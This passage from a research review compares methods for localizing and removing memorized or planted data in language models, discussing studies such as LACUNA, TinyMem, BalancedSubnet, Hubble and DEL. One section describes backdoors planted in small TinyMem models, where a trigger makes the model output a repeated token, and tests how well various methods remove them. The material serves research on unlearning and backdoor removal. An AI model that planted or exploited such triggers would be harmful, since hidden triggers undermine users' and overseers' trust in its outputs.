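| Change on academic questions (MMLU), in points | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit damaged the retained answers about as much as the forgotten ones. MemFlex mostly kept the right token ranked first for the retained answers, but the model gave those answers a far lower probability.

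The AUCs hardly vary between the four kinds of detail or between the two models. AlphaEdit and MemFlex score 0.500 or 0.501 every time, SimNPO scores between 0.512 and 0.516, and the oracle scores between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle's score is bound to be high because it can't change anything outside the mask. It would be about 0.915 if 83% of the masked weights had changed and the rest had stayed exactly the same, which could happen if some updates were too small for the model's number format.

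SimNPO changes planted weights slightly more than others, but it probably doesn't distinguish the forget groups' weights from the retained groups' weights. When Boglioni and colleagues counted all six masks as correct, instead of only the forget masks, SimNPO's AUC for e-mail addresses rose from 0.515 to 0.519. If SimNPO treated both sets of weights exactly alike, an AUC of 0.519 for all six masks would imply about 0.516 for the forget masks alone, which is close to the measured 0.515.

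Low precision did not prevent forgetting, at least as measured by the models' answers. In the seven other tests (three more kinds of detail in the 1B model and four in OLMo3 7B), MemFlex removed the answers about as thoroughly as the oracle or more so. For phone numbers in the 1B model, 1.5% of the tokens were still correct after MemFlex and 6.3% after the oracle.

To test whether the details were really gone, Boglioni and colleagues tuned each model again on questions and answers about other people, who were in neither set. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail leak at least once in 200 attempts. Large parts of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Less came back after SimNPO, though it still leaked some addresses, and the oracle leaked the least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precision is linked to real erasure.

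The link is weaker for numerical details. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO, with an AUC of about 0.515, resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. MemFlex, with an AUC of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. When SimNPO and the oracle did leak, they tended to leak the same people's details, which suggests that some details are hard to remove with either method. The 7B model also leaked much less than the 1B model overall, but Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether it was more secure or the attack was too weak for it.

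SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model came with a drop in MMLU score of 25 to 31 points, depending on the detail, while the oracle never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points. A model with that much damage might leak less simply because it answers everything worse.

The choice of forget and retain sets may also help to explain why imprecise methods did so well before the extra tuning. The two sets always cover different kinds of detail, because some methods did badly in early trials when both covered the same kind. A model could therefore pass by refusing to give out anybody's e-mail address, as long as it still answered the retained questions about other details. It could do this without changing the weights that hold particular addresses, and tuning on other people's addresses could easily undo it. The oracle could take the same shortcut within its mask, so the design doesn't show how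 much of its forgetting is specific to the 100 people.

### Why picking the right components scores 0.5

The planted weights are scattered at random, so every large component contains about the same share of them. This means that no choice is correct for a method that selects whole components.

Suppose a method selects some components that together hold a share c of the model's weights, and changes every weight in them by the same amount. Because of the random scattering, a share c of the planted weights changes, and so does a share c of the others. If we draw one weight of each kind, there are three possibilities:

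- Only the planted weight changed, with probability c(1 − c).
- Only the other weight changed, also with probability c(1 − c).
- Both changed or neither did, with probability c² + (1 − c)². This is a tie and counts as half.

The AUC is then

c(1 − c) + ½ · (c² + (1 − c)²) = ½

for any value of c, whichever components the method picked. AlphaEdit might have chosen the five layers that matter most for recalling an e-mail address, and its score would still be 0.5 unless its edits also favoured planted weights over their immediate neighbours.

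Boglioni and colleagues partly checked this by also computing precision for AlphaEdit and MemFlex within only the components each method could edit. Precision was no better, so the low scores don't come merely from counting weights the methods had to leave alone. But the check can't show whether the methods chose good components, because it takes that choice as given.

Scoring well may be hard even for a method that trains single weights. The gradient for a weight in V depends on how active its neuron is and how much its output entry affects the loss, but not on whether the weight was in a mask. Each row and column of V has roughly the same share of planted weights, so a plain gradient step should be about as large inside the mask as outside it. Scores based on the size of the change would then start near 0.5, even if the gradient were computed from exactly the right data.

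Reversal scores have a better chance of identifying the masked weights. Planting moved these weights in a direction that made the personal details more likely, so removal should push them back. The other weights moved only in response to ordinary text, so removal is less likely to reverse their changes. SimNPO's best result on any score was still only 0.516, possibly because the ordinary text also moved the masked weights and hid much of this signal.

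LACUNA therefore shows that these methods spread their changes well beyond the planted weights, but it does not show that their way of choosing layers or modules is useless. Testing whether it is useless would require masks made of whole neurons and attention heads.

### Removal from the true region and from a random one

Whether precision matters at all is a separate question, and Lee and colleagues designed their experiments to answer it. Any method can forget more by damaging the model more, so they compared methods across the whole trade-off between forgetting and keeping. They did this as follows:

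1. Run the removal until the model gives almost none of the forgotten answers.
2. Blend the weights of the resulting model with those of the model before removal, in 20 steps from all-old to all-new.
3. For each blend, measure how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest correctly. The less it needs, the higher the "extraction strength".
4. Plot extraction strength on the retain set against 1 minus extraction strength on the forget set, and measure the area under the curve.

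They call this area AUES, and higher is better. Their other measure, MU95, is TOFU's forgetting score for the blend that still has 95% of its original general usefulness. This score is negative, and values closer to zero are better.

They began with models that had learned all 4,000 TOFU questions through normal fine-tuning, with nothing planted. For each localization method, they restricted removal to the 10% of value vectors with the highest scores and compared the result with removal restricted to a random 10%. The removal objective was NPO, an older objective related to SimNPO that measures an answer's probability relative to its probability under the model before removal.

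| Region | AUES, LLaMA3.1-8B | MU95, LLaMA3.1-8B | AUES, OLMo2-7B | MU95, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random regions did better in all 12 comparisons. Lee and colleagues then ran three more tests of WAGLE on the LLaMA model: one with 5% of the vectors, one with another removal objective, and one with WAGLE's original scores for single weights. WAGLE was ahead in two of these six comparisons, each time by 0.005 in AUES. In total, random regions were ahead in 16 of 18 comparisons.

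The learning rates suggest that the localization methods found vectors that strongly influenced the answers being removed. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each region to reach nearly complete forgetting. On the main test, the random regions needed a rate six times higher than the vectors picked by Activations or WAGLE, probably because changing the selected vectors affected those answers more. But the selected vectors seem to have strongly influenced other answers too.

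These results could simply mean that the methods picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in a random 10% of the value vectors, as described earlier, and then removed it either from that true region or from another random 10% outside it. They used four removal objectives:

- WGA (weighted gradient ascent) raises the loss on the forgotten answers, most of all for tokens that the model predicts confidently.
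- NPO makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were before removal.
- DPO trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the forgotten answer.
- RMU pushes the model's internal state at one layer in a random direction whenever a forgotten question comes up.

The table gives the average AUES over five random draws of the regions.

| Objective | LLaMA3.1-8B, random region | LLaMA3.1-8B, true region | OLMo2-7B, random region | OLMo2-7B, true region |
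|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both measures, the true region did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the random region in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). The experiment on computer-generated personal records gave much the same result, with an AUES of 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

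The averages in the table never differ by more than 0.007, while the gaps between random regions and localization methods in the earlier test were as large as 0.074. If the true region has an advantage on these measures, it is small, though a high p-value doesn't prove that two regions are equally good, especially with five draws.

### Matching the outputs of every layer

Lee and colleagues considered another explanation, that training might not benefit from having the right region because all four objectives specify how the model should behave but not what the value vectors should return to. They therefore tried a more direct objective on the LLaMA model, training it so that the output of every feed-forward block matched what it was before the forget set was planted. Training random regions achieved this about as well as training the true one.

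This is less strange than it sounds, because a value vector's effect on the output can be cancelled by changes to other vectors. In one layer, let T be the planted neurons and R a random set. Planting added

Σ hᵢ · Δvᵢ, summed over i in T

to the output. Changes to the vectors in R cancel this if

Σ hᵢ · Δvᵢ, summed over i in R

has the same size and the opposite sign. For a single token, such a change exists as long as at least one neuron in R is active. LLaMA3.1-8B has an average of about 1,430 neurons per layer in a 10% region. Exact cancellation is therefore possible for up to about 1,430 tokens with sufficiently different activations, and a good approximation may be possible for many more.

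But a removal method can cancel a planted effect without removing it, and the effect can then return. Suppose a planted vector adds 3 to the score of an answer the model is meant to forget, and the method changes another neuron's vector so that it subtracts 3. The model stops giving the answer. If a new wording or later tuning then reduces the second neuron's activation to a fifth of its earlier level, the neuron subtracts only 0.6, and 2.4 of the original 3 comes back. Restoring the planted vector to its value before planting would have left no effect to return.

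Lee and colleagues did not tune their models again after removal, so they can't tell these two situations apart. Other work suggests the difference can be large. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a model to match the outputs of an "oracle" with the desired behaviour. When they later trained both on the forget set, the matched model relearned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs relearned at about the oracle's speed, so the matched model's faster relearning probably came from something left in its original weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) similarly describes reversible and irreversible forgetting that look alike on measures of a model's output.

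### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise removal is more robust, while Lee and colleagues conclude that the weights one has to change are not strictly determined. Both studies use an oracle that knows the true region, but they compare it with different things.

| | Boglioni and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the oracle competes with | AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO | The same objective on a random region |
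| Same number of weights? | No | Yes |
| Same removal objective? | No | Yes |
| Further tuning to bring data back? | Yes | No |
| Result for the oracle | Leaks least for e-mail addresses; ties with SimNPO on numerical details | No clear advantage |

Lee and colleagues have the better control because their two runs differ only in which value vectors may change, so any difference in results would be due to location. But they measure only forgetting and retention, and these may depend much less on location than resurfacing does.

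Boglioni and colleagues measure resurfacing, but their oracle differs from SimNPO in more than where it makes changes. It changes at most 15% of the maskable weights and uses a different loss and different settings. In the 1B model, for example, the retain loss had a weight of 1 for the oracle and 0.01 for SimNPO. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run of gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, or on the whole model. The oracle's low leakage may come from changing the right weights, but it could also come from changing few weights, from the loss, or from the settings.

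The oracle's mask also contains none of the weights that hold the retained people's details, so it can't damage those weights. That might explain its good retention even if targeting the forgotten people's weights brought no benefit. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, show that separation can reduce damage even when the removal method has no information about where the knowledge is. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, using masked training to separate biology from other subjects to varying degrees. At the same level of forgetting, removing biology from the best-separated models did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge with two of the three methods, and about three-quarters as much with the third.

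### Evidence from other tests

A few other experiments include part of what is missing from these two, and they point in different directions.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* changed which sport a model associated with certain athletes, limiting training either to layers that look up facts about a person or to components chosen by their effect on the output. It also tested random regions of equal size. After retraining on half of the original facts, the models recovered about 20% of the other half if the edit had been in the lookup layers, and as much as 63% if it had been in components chosen by causal tracing. This suggests that the location of an edit can affect how much of the original knowledge resurfaces. But the facts came from ordinary training, so nobody knows their true location. Retraining was also informative on only this editing task, because the facts in the others were either too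 easy or too hard to recover in every case.

An experiment on image classifiers found no such effect. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares removing classes through a mask of supposedly important weights with removing them through a random mask of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the removed classes were about equally recoverable either way, with an average difference of 0.6 percentage points. LACUNA lacks this kind of control, although the important weights here were again only estimated.

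Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted each fact in one of two sets of trainable weights. Their localization score identified the set that held the fact with an AUC of 0.981, but that set was the better place to remove the fact in only 17 of 36 cases. In 35 of the 36, removal worked better in the set made of small added LoRA matrices, largely regardless of which set held the fact. This supports Lee and colleagues, but it may be due more to how easy LoRA matrices are to train than to anything about location in general.

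Qian and colleagues suggest choosing weights by the predicted effect of the removal step, including its side effects, so the best choice depends on the objective. On data based on TOFU, the sets they chose for the NPO and SimNPO objectives shared only about a quarter of their weights. If location alone decided which weights to change, the two sets should have been much more alike.

The best place may also shift during removal. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for a task during fine-tuning and found that attention components changed a lot, while feed-forward components stayed fairly stable. If this also applies to removal, a fixed region is a bigger problem for LACUNA, whose masks include attention weights, than for Lee and colleagues, who planted facts only in value vectors.

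### The experiment that would decide

The disagreement could be settled with LACUNA's existing models, by giving the oracle's loss different weights to change:

1. Run gradient difference on the true forget mask, on several random masks of the same size, and on all the weights. Draw the random masks from the 70% of maskable weights outside all six groups, so that they also avoid the retained people's details, and take the same number of weights from each matrix as the true mask does.
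2. Adjust the learning rate separately for each run. The random masks may need larger steps, as the random regions did in the work of Lee and colleagues.
3. Compare runs that have reached the same level of forgetting, with similar retention and general ability.
4. Tune all the models again in the same way and count how many people's details come back.
5. Repeat everything with SimNPO's loss.

If the true mask leaks less than the random masks, location matters for erasure even though it makes little difference to the answers before tuning. If the true and random masks leak equally little, and less than removal from the whole model, the benefit comes from changing fewer weights. If all three leak about the same amount when using the same loss, the oracle's advantage over SimNPO probably came from its loss or its settings.

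The test would need several random masks and more than one kind of detail. With 100 people in the forget set, a difference between 10 and 20 leaks is only about two standard errors, and the better methods may leak fewer than that.

Lee and colleagues could run a similar test on their own models by retraining them on half of the forgotten questions and testing them on the other half. They also have the model from before the forget set was planted, which shows how fast a model learns these answers when it has never seen them. If removal from the true region erases the data, the model should relearn at about that speed. If removal only cancels the planted effect, the model should relearn faster.

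## Tests that plant known data but let training decide where it goes

When experimenters use a mask, they know where planted knowledge is stored only because the mask stops the model from storing it anywhere else. Another approach is to mix new text into the training data and let every weight change. Experimenters then know what text they added and how often it appeared, but not which weights store it, so they can't calculate a localization method's recall or AUC. Instead, they ablate whatever the method picks and measure what the model loses.

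### What an ablation shows when the location is unknown

These tests usually measure how much of the planted text the model can still produce and how much worse it has become at everything else. Planting makes both results easier to interpret because experimenters can train a second model without the planted text and see how a model that never learned it behaves. They can also change one property of the text, such as the number of repetitions, and keep the rest of the training the same.

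An ablation result can still have several explanations. If switching off 1% of the neurons removes a planted story and does no other harm, recall must have depended on something in that 1%. But most of those neurons may be irrelevant, and switching off a different 1% might have worked as well. If the ablation also ruins the model's grammar, the method may have picked the wrong neurons, or it may have picked the right ones and they also handle grammar.

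### Planted wrong labels

Some earlier experiments planted wrong labels in a classifier's training data. A model that learns to call a certain photo of a dog a ship has memorized that photo, because no general rule would lead to that label.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that memorization in image classifiers often depends on a small set of neurons, which may be spread across many layers. This conflicts with several earlier studies, which concluded that early layers learn general features and deeper layers memorize the exceptions. The paper also introduces example-tied dropout, a training method that keeps most neurons always active and switches on a few others only for particular examples. Turning off those few neurons after training cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 99% to 3% on the photos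 of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled images fell only slightly, and the ones the model now got wrong were atypical or ambiguous. This shows that training can confine exceptions to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four small 12-layer transformers on 12 language classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They planted wrong labels in 15% of the training examples and also trained a twin of each model on the correct labels. Then they copied layers from the twin into the model with the planted labels and counted how many of those labels it no longer predicted.

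For most combinations of model and task, copying any single layer removed less than 15% of the planted labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to copy 7 to 10 layers to remove all the planted labels. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, but the better a model did on new examples of a task, the more it relied on deeper layers for the mislabelled examples. Dankers and Titov conclude that the layers work together, each moving a mislabelled example a little closer to its wrong class. They studied the examples as a group, so a single example may still depend on fewer layers.

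The two findings are compatible because a few neurons in each of many layers would produce both. A method that ranks neurons within every layer could find this pattern, but one that looks for a single responsible layer would miss it.

Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on a known answer before applying them to models where nobody knew the answer. They trained the whole model on one task but let only two chosen layers learn from the task with wrong labels. Copying layers, or resetting them and retraining on correct examples, identified the right layers almost every time. Probes and gradients ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing, and on Pythia the gradients barely beat chance. Dankers and Titov point out that the test favors methods that replace whole layers, because the labels were planted in whole layers. The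 results still gave them a reason to trust some of their methods less.

### Sequences inserted into Pythia's training

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted whole passages. They took versions of Pythia saved partway through training and continued the training twice, on the same data in the same order. In one run, they occasionally replaced a training example with one of 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected. A passage typically appeared once in every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. At frequencies in this range, Pythia memorizes some ordinary text but not all of it.

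One exposure was not enough to memorize a passage. After seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 examples, the model with 6.9 billion weights could repeat at most about 12 tokens in a row. Versions from later in training memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also planted shuffled copies of the passages, and the models usually memorized less of these. If a model stored each text as an arbitrary string under a unique label, the shuffled copies should have been at least as easy to memorize. The models seem to have used what they had already learned about language.

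To find out what triggers recall, Huang and colleagues gave a model the opening of a memorized text and replaced its running state at one token and one layer with the state from an unrelated text. A change in the next predicted token showed that the token depended on that state. Only some of the memorized tokens depended on the opening, and the share fell further into the text. The model could produce the others by ordinary prediction. They also tested several removal methods, which often failed to remove the memorized text and made the models worse in general. They conclude that verbatim memory does not come from specific weights or mechanisms.

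Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the states are spread over the opening. It doesn't show that the weights producing those states are spread out too, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a small group of weights could produce states at many tokens. Even storage that is spread out can be easy to break. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the training influences behind memorized text were spread across Pythia, yet setting a tiny share of its weights to zero stopped the recitation.

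If only some tokens depend on memory, a localization method that averages over a whole passage will partly be measuring ordinary prediction. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* describes a way to tell them apart, by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen the text less often. For token x_t the score is

log P_model(x_t | earlier tokens) − log P_reference(x_t | earlier tokens)

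In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its score is near zero. The digits score high if only the first model has memorized them. In experiments where one model was trained on canaries and its twin was not, the score identified the tokens whose probability the canary had raised most, with an AUC of 0.99. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive score. None of the five methods in INJ makes this comparison between models.

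### Canaries and natural stories

Memorization researchers often use canaries, which are random strings, because a model can't guess them. But most text that people want removed from a model, such as a news article or a page of a novel, resembles the rest of the training data. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this resemblance matters.

As in their masking experiment, they repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 seen once, but they used no masks, so every story could change all the weights. For comparison, they trained a second model whose repeated texts were stories with random tokens attached. Both models saw the same number of repeated texts the same number of times, so they differed mainly in how natural those texts were.

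Ghosal and colleagues then ran Hard Concrete and integrated gradients on both models, using the code that Chang and colleagues had released for INJ. They switched off the highest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer, and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated texts and on new stories. They repeated this for different shares.

Both methods raised the loss on the repeated texts, so both had found neurons that mattered for recall. But both did more damage to the model when the repeated texts were natural. The difference was larger for integrated gradients, which worked very well on the canaries and much less well on the stories. Hard Concrete worked poorly on both. During training, the loss on the repeated stories had fallen along with the loss on new ones, with no separate phase in which the model mainly memorized.

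The amounts of forgetting are hard to compare because a canary's loss has much further to rise. If its tokens are drawn evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a model that has never seen the canary will have a loss of about log 50,257, or 10.8, per token. A simple story has a much lower loss even for a model that has never seen it, and raising the loss above that level means damaging the model's ability to predict stories in general. The damage to new stories is a fairer comparison, since Ghosal and colleagues measured it the same way for both models, and it supports the same conclusion.

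The results also differ from those in INJ, where Hard Concrete found more planted neurons than integrated gradients in every setting. Here integrated gradients generally did less damage. In INJ, every wrongly selected neuron lowers the score equally, whereas in an ablation test the damage depends on how much the model needs that neuron for English. Hard Concrete looks for neurons that together are enough to recite a text, and these probably include many that all stories need. A method can therefore be better at finding planted neurons but worse for removing text.

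### Why training may store natural text in shared features

Ghosal and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such mixing. They analyse a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers, which makes it equivalent to a single matrix W. The network learns many examples that appear once and one that repeats. Each input shares some features with the others, as stories share vocabulary and grammar, and has some that are unique to it.

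The network could memorize the repeated example by attaching the answer to its unique features. No other example uses these, so someone could later delete the connection without doing any harm. It could also memorize the example by adjusting how it treats the shared features. The argument that training avoids the harmless option has four steps:

1. From a suitable starting point, gradient descent with very small steps ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries in W, out of all those that fit the data. This is an earlier result about such networks.
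2. That sum equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, where the σ's (the singular values of W) measure how strongly W acts in each of its directions.
3. Suppose the network has to change its output by an amount d to memorize the example. Using the unique features adds one new direction of strength d, which increases the sum by d².
4. Using the shared features spreads the change over the k directions that W already has and one new one. Each gains at most d/(k + 1), so the sum increases by at most

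(2d / (k + 1)) · (σ₁ + … + σₖ) + d² / (k + 1)

Ghosal and colleagues assume that d is greater than 1 and that each existing strength is below 1/(2k), which makes the increase in step 4 smaller than d². With d = 2 and nine existing directions of strength 0.05, unique features would add 4 to the sum, while shared features would add at most 0.58. Many small changes add less to a sum of squares than one large change, so training does not end at the solution that keeps the memory separate.

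The proof assumes that the network can memorize the example in either way, including with changes to the shared features as small as step 4 requires. It also rules out only complete separation, so a network that kept 90% of the memory in unique features would be consistent with it. Real transformers are neither linear nor trained with such small steps. The argument makes the experimental result less surprising, but it doesn't show how much of a story's memory is shared in a real model.

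If the neurons that store the story also store other things, no localization method can find a set of neurons that holds only the story. Gradient masks can force the story apart from the rest, but the other weights then come to depend on the reserved ones.

### TinyMem and BalancedSubnet

BalancedSubnet is a removal method that, like MemFlex and WAGLE, takes account of the text a model should keep. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* tests this approach on TinyMem, whose models have 2 to 16 layers and between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights. Some learn number sequences, and others learn from Wikipedia. Their developers planted two kinds of data:

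- Noise changes some entries in a sequence by 1. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. The model counts as having memorized a noisy sequence if it sees the first 50 tokens of the original and continues with the exact 50 tokens of the noisy version.
- Backdoors replace everything after a trigger with one repeated token.

The models fully learned backdoors within five passes through the data but took much longer to memorize noise. The developers tested the number models' backdoors on sequences held out of training, so those models must have learned a rule about the trigger. Removing a backdoor is therefore a different task from removing a memorized text.

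The comparison includes the five methods from INJ, which pick neurons, and six that pick individual weights. Three of the six rank weights by their gradients. Greedy removes one weight at a time, Durable removes the highest-ranked weights in each layer, and Durable-agg ranks weights across the whole model. Second-order unlearning (SOU) also estimates the curvature of the loss. Subnet learns which weights to switch off to raise the loss on the planted data as much as possible.

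BalancedSubnet extends Subnet by including other data. It works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily set the weights with the highest absolute scores in each layer to zero. The experimenter chooses how many.
3. Run the reduced model on a mixture of planted and other sequences, and compute w · ℓ(other) − (1 − w) · ℓ(planted), where w sets the balance.
4. Adjust the scores to lower this quantity, leaving the weights themselves unchanged. To get a gradient, the program treats each on-off switch as if it were smooth.
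5. Repeat for up to 20 passes, then set the chosen weights to zero permanently.

The table shows results for four-layer models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of planted data the model still reproduces (lower is better). The second is accuracy in percent for the number models (higher is better) and perplexity for the language models (lower is better).

| Method | Unit | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Language, noise | Language, backdoor |
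|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | Neuron | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Slimming | Neuron | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Activations | Neuron | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| Integrated gradients | Neuron | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0 / 95.5 | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 |
| Zero-Out | Neuron | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
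| Greedy | Weight | 6.0 / 95.9 | 98.6 / 96.7 | 0 / 70.9 | 95.1 / 105.2 |
| SOU | Weight | 0.8 / 87.0 | 49.1 / 76.1 | 1.3 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.1 |
| Durable | Weight | 0.8 / 94.3 | 28.0 / 85.8 | 0.2 / 58.8 | 93.5 / 190.0 |
| Durable-agg | Weight | 1.0 / 94.3 | 24.7 / 86.2 | 0.4 / 71.5 | 100 / 612.5 |
| Subnet | Weight | 0.8 / 92.8 | 1.1 / 61.6 | 0 / 60.4 | 96.8 / 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weight | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.8 | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 |

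BalancedSubnet is the only method that removes nearly all the planted data in all four settings, and it lowers the number models' accuracy by less than one point. It does worst on language backdoors, where it raises perplexity from 63 to 72, but no other method removes more than a few of these backdoors.

The paper suggests that picking weights allows more precision than picking neurons. In this table, the extra term for other data seems to matter more. Subnet also picks weights but lacks that term, and its accuracy on number backdoors drops to 61.6%, while Hard Concrete, which picks neurons, keeps 96.9%. The paper doesn't include a neuron-level method with the same extra term, which would be the natural comparison.

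BalancedSubnet also had more chances to do well. The developers report each method's best run, and they tried 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet, compared with 18 for Hard Concrete and Slimming and five for Activations, Zero-Out and integrated gradients. The planted data may also remain in a model that scores 0%, because a sequence counts as removed if even one of its 50 tokens is wrong. A model that still got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce only about 8% of the sequences.

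The more basic problem is that BalancedSubnet trains its mask on the same thing the test measures. It searches for any set of weights whose removal stops the model from recalling the planted data and leaves the rest intact. A set that merely interrupts recall would meet that criterion as well as the set that stores the data, so a good score shows only that the weights are useful to remove. INJ or LACUNA could test whether the method also finds the weights where data was planted.

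Example-tied dropout did badly here. In the number models with noise, it removed all the planted sequences, but accuracy fell from 97.0% to 41.6%. The language models trained with it never learned to predict ordinary text.

BalancedSubnet's advantage also held in two larger Pythia models, whose memorized texts came from ordinary training and were not planted. In the 2.8-billion-weight model, it lowered the share of memorized texts from 53.5% to 9.1%, while perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. Hard Concrete removed about as much memorization, but perplexity rose to 31.8. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, BalancedSubnet lowered the share from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7.

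### The Hubble models

TinyMem takes little compute to use because its models are tiny. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted data in models large enough to resemble ordinary ones. They trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion weights, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they trained a standard model and a perturbed one, which was also trained on the planted texts.

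The planted texts include biographies, chat conversations, passages from books and questions from standard tests. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed documents already containing it from the web text. Together, the copies make up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general tests. Many of the biographies follow a template with nine details, including a birthday, an e-mail address and a long random identifier.

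A sentence found on the web may be memorized because it is simple or because it is common. Hubble separates these effects by randomly assigning how many times each text is repeated, regardless of its content. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on more text memorized the inserted texts less strongly at the same number of copies. In other models with 1 billion weights, they inserted the texts during only part of the training. Memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter had faded by the end, while texts from the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

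They also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. When the number of repetitions was high, the larger of these models was better at giving a person's details from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Researchers could use these two models to test whether a method picks different neurons for a memorized text and for a fact that the model can state in new words.

Hubble's removal test is stricter than TinyMem's because it requires precision among very similar texts. Wei and colleagues took texts that the largest perturbed model had seen 256 times, tried to remove half of them from the model and checked the effect on the other half. A perfect method would make the model behave like the standard model on the first half and leave its behavior on the second half unchanged. None of the three methods they tried came close, and all of them degraded the model's performance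 on the texts it was supposed to keep, even when those texts served as the retain set.

These removal methods retrain the model, and Wei and colleagues did not test any localization methods, but they suggest using the random biographies as canaries to find out whether knowledge sits in particular weights. The biographies assigned to appear zero times would make a good control, because they follow the same template but the model has never seen them. A localization method will still return its full number of neurons for one of these. If it returns the same neurons for a memorized biography, those neurons probably process the template and are little evidence of where the model keeps that person's details.

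## Whether the results carry over to knowledge learned in ordinary training

A localization method that finds the neurons holding planted information may still fail on text that a model memorized during ordinary training. Chang and colleagues therefore paired INJ with a second test, DEL, which uses texts that three models had already memorized. Nobody knows which weights hold those texts, so DEL ablates the neurons a method picks and measures what the model loses.

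### How DEL works

Pythia's developers published its training data, so Chang and colleagues could search it directly. They drew 102,400 passages at random and ran the same checks on Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B:

1. Give the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and test it on the next 48. Keep the passage if the model predicts at least 90% of those tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones.
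2. Let the model write the 48 tokens by itself. Drop the passage if the result is more than 20 character edits away from the original.
3. Drop passages whose continuation has fewer than 16 distinct tokens, since these are mostly repetition.
4. Among near-duplicates, keep only the passage the model knows best.

Between 500 and 1,000 passages remained for each model, and the test uses 505 of them. GPT-2 XL needed a different approach because OpenAI has not released its training data. A search of public collections found fewer than ten memorized texts, so Chang and colleagues collected 105 by hand, including famous quotations, poems, software licences, mailing addresses and the signs of the zodiac.

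For each target text, a method names the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest, where ablation damages all memorized texts alike. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% means about 82 neurons in each of 31 layers, or roughly 2,500 in total. With those neurons off, the test takes three measurements:

- The loss of the target is the fall in the share of its continuation tokens that the model predicts correctly.
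- The loss of other memorized texts is the same fall, averaged over all the remaining texts in the collection.
- The change on random text is the rise in perplexity on 2,048 ordinary passages.

The table gives the first two measures, in percentage points, when 0.5% of the neurons are off. All three models start at about 99% accuracy or higher.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: target / others | Pythia-2.8B: target / others | Pythia-6.9B: target / others |
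|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
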